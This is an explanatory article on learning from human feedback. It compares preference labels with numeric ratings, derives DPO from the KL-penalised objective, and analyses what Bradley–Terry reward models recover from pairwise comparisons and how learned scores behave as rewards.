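# Comparing preference-based and reward-based learning from feedback

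## Preference labels, ratings and what is being compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for how well it did, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its average reward. The rule it uses to choose actions is called its policy. In a board game, the reward is easy to define as one for a win and zero for a loss. Nobody has a good formula for rewarding a chatbot or a robot that scrambles eggs, so developers ask people to judge the system's behaviour and train it on those judgements.

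People can give these judgements in two main forms. A rating is a number for a single item on an absolute scale, such as 4 out of 5 for one answer. A preference label records which of two items is better. Researchers have long asked which form is better for training, but the discussion is hard to follow because papers use "preference-based" and "reward-based" for several different contrasts.

### One pair of answers, labelled twice

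In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators both rate and compare two chatbot answers to the same prompt. Annotators first rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then picked one of six statements, running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared that neither answer was valid. The team left out an "equally good" option to stop annotators from staying neutral.

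Annotators often prefer one of two answers that have the same helpfulness rating. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found a consistent preference in 45.5% of such cases. An example in the annotators' guidelines shows how this can happen. It compares two answers to a request to describe photosynthesis and the effect of light intensity on it. The first answer sets out the stages in a numbered list, and the second covers much the same ground in three short paragraphs. Both are correct, but according to the guidelines the first is slightly better because of its formatting and a few extra facts. If an annotator rated both answers 3 for helpfulness, the ratings would be identical, but the preference label would still mark the first as better.

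In reinforcement learning, the chatbot is a policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives the probability that it produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The reward is a function $r(x,y)$. The 3 and the "slightly better" are only evidence about that function. Developers usually fit a reward model to this evidence. The reward model is a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a score, which serves as the reward in training. Theorists often assume that people's labels reflect some definite reward, called the true reward, which is known only in simulations.

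A rating gives one item a number, whereas a preference label puts two items in order. Feedback can also compare two items and record how strong the preference is, as the six-statement scale above does. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, went further and asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, which gives a sum of money for each pair. They also doubt that ordinary ratings are as numeric as they look, since an answer rated 1 is not in any meaningful sense a fifth as good as one rated 5.

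### Why preference labels became the usual choice

In principle, numeric ratings should be more useful than preference labels. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) point out in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that anyone who knows the rewards of two items can work out which is preferable, but can't work out the rewards from the preference. ("RLHF" is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Whitfill and Slocum illustrate how preference labels can mislead by leaving out the size of a difference. In their example, one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another has slightly better wording on two others. A count of preference labels favours the second chatbot by two to one.

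Early systems learned from numerical feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the field back to methods such as TAMER (2009), in which a human trainer gave the reward directly, and dates the preference-based alternative to two independent papers from 2011. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought that alternative to large neural networks. Contractors watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores.

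Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) make a similar argument about chatbots in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*. They argue that no scale measures the quality of a reply objectively, that annotators bring personal bias to a scale, and that the same annotator may rate the same reply differently on another day. Researchers believe that choices between a few items suffer less from these problems, and Ji and colleagues cite some empirical studies in support. By the mid-2020s, using preference labels had become customary, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) calls reward models fitted to them in the standard way "conventional".

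Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observe that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. This part of the usual justification for comparisons is a good reason to prefer them to demonstrations, but not to ratings, because rating an answer does not require writing one either.

The argument from information holds for the true reward, which can have any number of decimal places, but not for the ratings of the photosynthesis answers. The annotator preferred one answer but rated both 3, so the preference cannot be recovered from the ratings. A preference label therefore contains less information than the true reward, but it may well contain some that a person's rating lacks. Much of the confusion in this literature comes from conflating the true reward with a person's rating.

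Switching training methods later is also expensive. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the training method as an early decision that shapes costly data collection, because data in one format often do not transfer easily to the other.

### Three questions under one name

Label format is the kind of judgement collected from people, such as a rating or a preference. Ji and colleagues compare ratings with preference labels in theory, treating annotators as fallible in both cases. A fair experiment needs to use the same prompts and answers for both formats. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues add that each label should come from an annotator who was asked for that label, since subtracting one rating from another may not give the preference the annotator would have stated.

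Once preference labels have been collected, a developer can choose between two training routes: fitting a reward model to the labels and training the policy on its scores, or training the policy on the labels directly. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, call these routes "reward-based" and "reward-free". (DPO, Direct Preference Optimization, is the best-known direct method; PPO, Proximal Policy Optimization, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.) Both routes use preference labels and neither uses ratings, so better results from the "reward-based" route are not evidence that ratings are better than preference labels, though the term could suggest this.

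The question of the true reward is how much a learner loses by seeing only preferences instead of the reward itself. Wang, Liu and Jin use "reward-based" in this sense, to mean learning from a number that the environment supplies, such as the result of a game of Go. In their model, the learner submits two courses of action to a comparison oracle, which answers at random with probabilities that depend on the difference in true reward. The learner never sees that reward. They exclude human ratings from the scope of their paper. Christiano and colleagues made the comparison experimentally by training some agents on a game's own reward and others on comparisons alone.

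Kaufmann and colleagues' survey has a short section, "Preference-Based vs. Reward-Based Learning", that shows how easily different questions can be confused. They ask how far, if at all, comparisons are more suitable than numerical feedback, and then discuss one work by Ji and colleagues, where the numbers are biased human ratings, and another by Wang, Liu and Jin, where the numbers are the reward itself. The results neither conflict nor support each other, because an advantage for preference labels in the first work depends on assumptions about how badly people rate, and the second has no equivalent assumptions.

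An experiment can also involve more than one of these questions. In one variant, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparisons with the exact total reward of each clip and fitted the reward model to those totals. This resembles a test of label format, except that the ratings contain no human error. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained chatbots both through a reward model and directly with DPO. Their reward model was trained on the helpfulness ratings and then on the preference labels, while the DPO runs used only the preference labels, so any difference between the chatbots combines the effects of training route and label format.

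### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from preference labels to a reward model, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

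Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ turns the first form into the second. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

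Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters $\phi$ so that the labels actually collected are as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the other. Maximising the likelihood of the whole dataset $D$ is the same as minimising the average negative logarithm of the probability of each label:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

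A pair contributes 0.69 to the loss if the model scores both answers equally, 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 higher, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower. Developers make a small change to a trained language model to produce these scores, adding a final layer that outputs one number instead of the next word.

Fitting to ratings is simpler. If an annotator gave the answer $y$ a rating $s$, the loss is the squared error $(r_\phi(x,y) - s)^2$, which depends on that answer alone. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change it. The loss therefore doesn't determine the absolute values of the fitted scores.

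Real labels do not fit the formula perfectly, so practitioners adjust it. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a wrong choice approaches zero as the difference in reward grows, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person responds at random. They also let people call two clips equally good, and counted each tie as half a preference for each clip.

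### Two-stage training

Once the reward model exists, the second stage trains the policy on its scores by reinforcement learning. Training for the highest score alone works badly, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has seen, and a policy free to roam will find odd answers that score well by mistake. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the chatbot as it was before this stage. The objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, is

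$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The penalty term KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers that the new policy produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Throughout this stage, the policy has to generate fresh answers and the reward model has to score each one, which is a large part of why the procedure takes so much compute. Most early systems used the PPO algorithm for this stage.

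### From the two-stage objective to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning and still aim at the same objective. The derivation begins with a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Written as one average, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right].$$

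Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, everything fits under one logarithm:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\, \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \,\right].$$

The denominator is almost a policy, except that its values over all possible answers need not add up to one. Let $Z(x)$ be their sum,

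$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and divide by it to get a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise can be written as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is minimised, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the reward $r$. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. If the reference policy gives two answers 50% each and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer 73% at $\beta = 1$ and 88% at $\beta = 0.5$.

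This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt and is expensive even to estimate. But one can also read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it is the same for $y_w$ and $y_l$, and subtraction removes it. With $\rho^*(x,y)$ standing for the ratio $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the difference is

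$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho^*(x,y_l).$$

What remains is to put this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss and replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, so that the ratio becomes $\rho_\theta(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

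Each ratio in this loss consists of two probabilities that a language model can compute for a given text. When training starts from the reference policy, both ratios equal one and each pair contributes 0.69 to the loss, the same as when a reward model scores both answers equally. Each update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The worse the policy currently orders the pair, the larger the update. Rafailov and colleagues report that without this weighting, the language model can degenerate.

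The predicted preference also depends on $\beta$. At the default of 0.1, a 73% predicted preference requires the ratio for the preferred answer to be about 22,000 times the ratio for the other. For long answers, small changes in the probability of each token can produce a difference this large, because the answer's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

DPO therefore does have a reward model, as the paper's subtitle ("Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model") suggests. The scaled log-ratio $\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$ serves as the learned score, so the name "reward-free" is slightly misleading. The derivation shows that the two routes match at the exact optimum if the policy is flexible enough to represent $\pi^*$ and the reference policy gives every answer some probability. In practice they can produce different policies, because training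 uses a limited set of pairs and stops short of the exact optimum. Two-stage training also scores new answers as the policy produces them, while basic DPO uses only the answers in the dataset. Both routes make the same assumption about human choice. Liu and colleagues note that DPO still relies on a single hidden reward and on the Bradley–Terry link from reward differences to choices, so we still need to ask what can be inferred about a reward from pairs, even without a separate reward model.

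## What fitting a reward model to pairs recovers

Suppose many people compare answers to the same prompt, and they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores equals the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so A scores about 1 higher than B, and B about 2 higher than C. A therefore scores about 3 higher than C, and the model predicts that people prefer A to C 95% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

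Now suppose people do compare them, and choose A only 70% of the time. The log-odds of that preference are 0.85, and no three scores can have gaps of 1 and 2 that add up to 0.85. Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss still produces scores, but they are a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset:

| Pair | Observed | Prediction, equal numbers of each pair | Prediction, ten times as many A–C pairs |
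|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73% | 60.5% | 54% |
| B over C | 88% | 75.5% | 69% |
| A over C | 70% | 82.5% | 72% |

With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted scores put A 0.43 above B and B 1.12 above C, and every prediction is wrong by 12.5 percentage points. More labels in the same proportions would not reduce these errors. With ten times as many A–C comparisons, the model's prediction for that pair is nearly right, but its predictions for the other two are wrong by 19 points. People's preferences are the same in both cases, so the scores partly reflect the developer's choice of which pairs to compare.

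### When one score per answer is enough

Most theory starts from a true reward and asks how well one can estimate it. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the dataset instead. For a given prompt, let $W(y,y')$ be the probability that a recorded comparison has $y$ as the preferred answer and $y'$ as the rejected one. The conditional preference distribution is

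$$\omega(y \succ y') = \frac{W(y,y')}{W(y,y') + W(y',y)}.$$

This is simply the share of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ that $y$ wins, and it exists whether or not any reward lies behind the labels. In the example, it consists of the three observed percentages. Bradley–Terry can reproduce it exactly if and only if each answer to the prompt has a positive number $h(y)$ that gives the odds of every preference as a ratio:

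$$\frac{\omega(y \succ y')}{1 - \omega(y \succ y')} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

The score is then $\log h$, and the odds have to multiply. With odds of 2.7 for A over B and 7.3 for B over C, the odds for A over C would have to be about 20. A 70% preference for A over C would mean odds of only 2.3.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, states the same condition as a test on loops of compared answers. Scores that fit exist if and only if the log-odds around every loop add up to zero, with the sign changed for each step that runs against the direction of the comparison. Here, the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.99 + 1.99 − 0.85 = 2.13, so no scores fit.

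Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that checking loops of three answers is enough if the preference probability is known for every pair. Their proof takes any one answer as a reference and scores every other answer by the log-odds of preferring it to the reference. If the log-odds around every loop of three add up to zero, the difference between two answers' scores is exactly the log-odds of preferring one to the other.

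Preferences can fail the test without being circular, as in the example, where the majorities consistently favour A over B over C. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) describes log-odds as the sum of a part that scores can represent and a cyclic part, and the order becomes circular only when the cyclic part dominates. Wills and colleagues prove that, if the preference probabilities and the predictions stay away from 0 and 1, a nonzero cyclic part leaves a minimum excess loss that a larger network cannot remove. The result also applies to DPO, because its log-ratios give each answer a single score too.

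Pukdee and colleagues also identify a way of generating data that guarantees a fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, preferred answers come from one distribution $p_+$ and rejected answers come independently from another, $p_-$. The odds between two answers are then

$$\frac{p_+(y\mid x)\,p_-(y'\mid x)}{p_+(y'\mid x)\,p_-(y\mid x)},$$

which has the required form, with score $\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$. Conversely, any preferences that Bradley–Terry can represent could have come from such a process. A developer can arrange this by pairing the outputs of a good generator with those of a bad one. The score then measures how much more typical an answer is of the good generator, which includes any harmless quirks that distinguish the two. Independence clearly fails when someone produces the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that Bradley–Terry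 may be the wrong model for such data.

### What the fit gives when no scores match

To see what the fit converges to, group the loss by pair. If people choose $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\omega$ and the model predicts $p$, the average loss on that pair is

$$-\omega\log p - (1-\omega)\log(1-p) = H(\omega) + \mathrm{KL}(\omega \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(\omega)$ measures how unpredictable the labels are and does not depend on the scores. Minimising the loss therefore minimises the average divergence between observed and predicted preferences, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. Pukdee and colleagues call this a projection, meaning that the fit converges to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences. If some Bradley–Terry model matches those preferences exactly, the divergence is zero and the fit recovers them on every pair that the data cover.

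They checked this on synthetic data by distorting a set of Bradley–Terry preferences so that no scores fitted them exactly, while keeping the closest model the same. As the number of labels grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the fitted scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, about as low as with undistorted preferences. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 percentage points, whereas without the distortion it fell from 6.9 to 2.8. A developer who saw the scores settle as data accumulated could easily conclude that the model was right.

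When every answer faces the same mix of opponents, the projection gives the highest score to the answer with the highest win rate, because at the best fit each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects this to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks candidates by how often they beat a randomly drawn rival. When labellers disagree, fitting one reward model to their pooled labels amounts to a Borda election, which favours answers that are broadly acceptable over answers that some people strongly prefer.

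### Differences that labellers overlook

Xing is concerned with a particular source of misfit, which is that people notice some differences more easily than others. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*,$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the difference in reward that the labeller would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is the attention that actually reaches this difference, and $\eta$ is a lean that has nothing to do with careful judgement, such as a liking for a familiar format. If $\beta$ is the same for every comparison and there is no lean, the fitted scores are the considered rewards on a different scale. If $\beta$ varies, the loops generally stop adding up to zero.

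An even split between two answers can therefore mean that they have about equal value ("hard because close") or that they differ in an important way that people could not see, such as a subtle error in fluent text ("hard because hidden"). Bradley–Terry gives the two answers equal scores in both cases.

Uneven attention can even change the ranking. In one of Xing's examples, the considered rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people find it hard to see what is wrong with C when it is next to A. At a moderate level of attention, they prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority in each pair agrees with the considered rewards. But if each pair is compared equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first, with fitted scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C.

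Xing applied the cycle test to real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contained 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A single score per chatbot therefore fits the votes closely but not exactly. The cyclic part is about 31% in the example where the ranking reverses, although a much smaller one could still swap two nearly tied answers. The test compares whole chatbots using votes pooled over many prompts and people, so it gives little evidence about how well scores fit individual answers. Xing notes that pooling can itself create cycles, so the result does not show that inattention is the cause.

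Passing the test would not show that the scores measure considered quality either. If people give every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, the bonuses cancel around each loop, and the fitted scores match the labels perfectly but include the bonus. Xing proves that any set of rewards is consistent with any observed preferences, given a suitable choice of biases. More labels of the same kind therefore cannot show which rewards are correct. That requires other evidence, such as labels from people with more time or better tools.

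### The free constant

Even if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, the loss does not determine the absolute values of the scores. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) states this as an equivalence between $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + C(x)$ for any function $C$ of the prompt.

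The free constant for each prompt causes trouble when a developer combines several reward models by taking the lowest of their scores, since a model with a low constant for some prompt would supply the minimum regardless of the answer. *Helping or Herding?* therefore adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average towards zero. The penalty fixes the constant by convention, without adding evidence about which prompts have better answers. DPO also fixes it by convention, since a policy's probabilities must add up to one. Because the constant is free, a Bradley–Terry score also provides no reliable threshold for a good answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tries to overcome this limitation by adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad".

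In practice, the constants are not arbitrary. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to select the best 30% of answers from a pool covering many prompts. They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for other answers to the same prompt. This kept every ranking within a prompt the same, but it replaced between 23% and 50% of the selected answers and lowered the selection's average helpfulness by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained only on preferences, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points, so their constants evidently carried useful information even though the loss did not require it. A likely reason is that one network scores all prompts, so features that make an answer better on one prompt also raise scores on others, though the preference labels do not guarantee this.

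### Scores that run off to infinity

The size of a gap is also uncertain when labels are few. Most preference datasets have one label per pair. If A won its only comparison with B, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ is the gap in A's favour. This is 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The equivalent in DPO is to drive the rejected answer's probability to zero relative to the preferred answer's.

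In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example of the damage this can do, using three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. That single label has a 27% chance of being wrong. If it is, the third option's score becomes infinitely higher than the first's, and a policy trained on these scores chooses the third option, whose true reward is 0. Zhu and colleagues argue that the same mechanism explains why a reward model's loss on unseen pairs can get worse after one pass through the training data. They propose gradually replacing the labels with the model's own predicted probabilities, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence.

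Statisticians who rank sports teams have the same problem. Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, restates a condition from 1957 for finite estimates: every group of competitors must have both beaten and lost to someone outside it. If the data fail this condition, one can penalise squared scores (ridge regularisation), add pseudo-games that credit both sides of every pair with a fraction $\delta$ of a win, or give each competitor a fractional win and loss against a phantom player whose score is fixed at zero. All three keep the score gaps finite. Ridge and the phantom player also fix the free constant, but pseudo-games don't because they depend only on gaps.

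With a single label, however, the regularisation determines the size of the gap. If A beat B once and $\delta$ is 1/2, the estimated chance that A wins again is 75% and the gap is 1.1. If $\delta$ is 1/98, the chance is 99% and the gap is 4.6. Neural reward models share parameters between pairs, and their training usually stops early. This also keeps scores finite, but the gaps then depend partly on when training stopped.

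### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues ask which datasets let a reward model learn the right order from a limited number of labels. They identify two factors. The margin is the difference in target score between two answers. When it is large, a moderate error in the estimated gap does not change which answer comes first. Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs determine the gaps between the answers in a test set:

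$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test answers}}(f-g)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two scoring functions the network can represent, $\Delta f$ is the difference $f$ assigns to a pair, and the variance is taken within each prompt. If two functions agree on every compared pair but disagree about the test answers, they fit the data equally well and $\lambda$ is zero. For example, suppose each answer has its own independent score, and people compare A only with B and C only with D. Adding a constant to both scores in one pair doesn't change the fit, so the comparisons don't determine whether A is better than C. The upper bound on the squared error in the gaps is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

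Their synthetic experiments used 16 items, with target scores produced by a small neural network. Spacing these scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when there were few labels, but helped less as labels were added. Choosing rejected answers that were all very bad or all very good lowered connectivity, and low connectivity was associated with low accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the margins were already large.

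They then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chatbot requests:

| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

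SHP, a dataset of Reddit posts and replies, did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But HH-RLHF gave slightly lower accuracy than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it has a larger margin and almost four times the connectivity. The best result also came from training and testing on the same kind of data. With only four datasets, the experiment supports connectivity as a useful warning sign but can't establish how much of the accuracy it explains. The test labels came from another reward model, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that model.

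### What accuracy on held-out pairs shows

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, or how often it gives the preferred answer the higher score. High accuracy is good evidence that the model orders similar pairs as similar labellers would. But no model can reach 100% when people disagree. Wills and colleagues give the maximum accuracy as the average of $\max(\omega, 1-\omega)$, the share of labels on the majority's side. For the three answers at the start of this section, with equal numbers of each pair, the maximum is 77%. The fitted model reaches it because it orders all three pairs correctly, even though each predicted probability is off by 12.5 percentage points.

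Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, so it does not test the size of the gaps between them. Multiplying every score by ten would leave accuracy unchanged. A calibration check does test the gaps, by measuring whether responses predicted to be preferred with 80% probability are preferred 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) reports that well-calibrated reward models also tend to be accurate, though some models do well on only one of the two measures.

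Pair accuracy also doesn't measure how well a reward model compares answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched reward models on ratings, with and without each prompt's average rating in the target. Among the larger models, those trained without the averages had slightly higher pair accuracy (76.1% against 75.3%), but the answers they selected across prompts were rated 0.12 points lower. In a related experiment on preference pairs with known ratings, models trained with the averages selected answers rated 0.18 points higher than those selected by Bradley–Terry models. In these experiments, ratings supplied information that comparisons within a prompt leave out.

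Held-out labels usually come from the same kind of people as the training labels, so a reward model loses no accuracy by missing a subtle error that those people also miss. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that scoring an answer wrongly has little effect on training if the policy almost never produces it. Their versions of accuracy that account for this usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

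The answers in a benchmark may also differ from those the policy writes during training. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies when used with PPO. The policies performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or had learned from different prompts from those used in PPO. A developer choosing a reward model should therefore test it on answers from the policy it will train.

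## When learned scores can be used as numeric rewards

A reward model that recovers only the order of outcomes may not be enough to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and a system has to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives A 70% of the time and C 30% of the time. The gamble is better because its average reward is 0.7. If B's reward were 0.8, taking B would be better, even though the order of the outcomes would be the same.

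In general, a gamble with probability $p$ of A and $1-p$ of C beats B if

$$p > \frac{r_B - r_C}{r_A - r_C}.$$

The fraction on the right is B's position on a scale that runs from C at 0 to A at 1. Adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the fraction unchanged. Learned scores can therefore have any zero point and any unit and still lead to the right choice. Other increasing transformations can change the fraction. Squaring the rewards 1, 0.8 and 0 keeps their order but moves B to 0.64, which makes the gamble wrongly appear better.

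### Picking one answer and maximising an average

Chatbot developers use learned scores in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. Reinforcement learning maximises an average score, usually minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy. The table compares these uses for the two sets of rewards. In the last three rows, A, B and C are answers to one prompt, and the reference policy gives each of them a third of the time.

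| | Rewards 1, 0.6, 0 | Rewards 1, 0.8, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Better of the gamble and B | Gamble | B |
| Highest-scoring answer | A | A |
| Result of best-of-two sampling | 56% A, 33% B, 11% C | 56% A, 33% B, 11% C |
| Best policy with a penalty of β = 1 | 49% A, 33% B, 18% C | 46% A, 37% B, 17% C |

The sizes of the rewards still matter in the last row, even though it involves no gamble and the policy could give A every time. The best penalised policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so the odds between two answers depend on the difference in their scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer can therefore correct for the unit of the scores by tuning β, but can't correct this way for a B score that is misplaced relative to the others.

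Without the penalty, a policy flexible enough to give the best answer to every prompt needs only scores that rank the answers correctly. But Razin and colleagues prove that policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn slowly when the policy's own answers all have similar scores, no matter how accurately the scores rank them.

Some developers deliberately change the sizes of the differences between scores. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) proposes a log-sigmoid transformation, $\log\sigma$, which levels off for high scores. Raising a score from 1 to 3 then adds 0.26 to the reward, but raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 0.04, so training gains little from improving answers that are already good. Bradley–Terry scores can be shifted by any constant for each prompt, so the developer must first choose a zero point, which determines which answers count as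 already good. *InfAlign* (2024) instead replaces each score with its percentile among the reference policy's answers to the same prompt, which no increasing transformation of the scores can change. The gap between two percentiles depends on how often the reference policy writes answers that score between them, not on how much better people find one answer than the other.

### Labels that do not determine the best policy

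Wang, Liu and Jin use gambles of this kind to prove two results about what preference labels do not determine. In their setting, an action leads at random to one of several final states. People compare only courses of action that occurred, so they can compare A with B, but not the gamble itself with B.

If labels have no noise and people always prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C, rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the labels perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5. A gamble with equal chances of A and C averages −0.25 under the first set and 0.25 under the second, while B is worth 0 under both. The labels therefore do not determine whether the gamble is better than B, and more labels would only repeat the same order. The wrong choice lowers the expected reward by a sixth of the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

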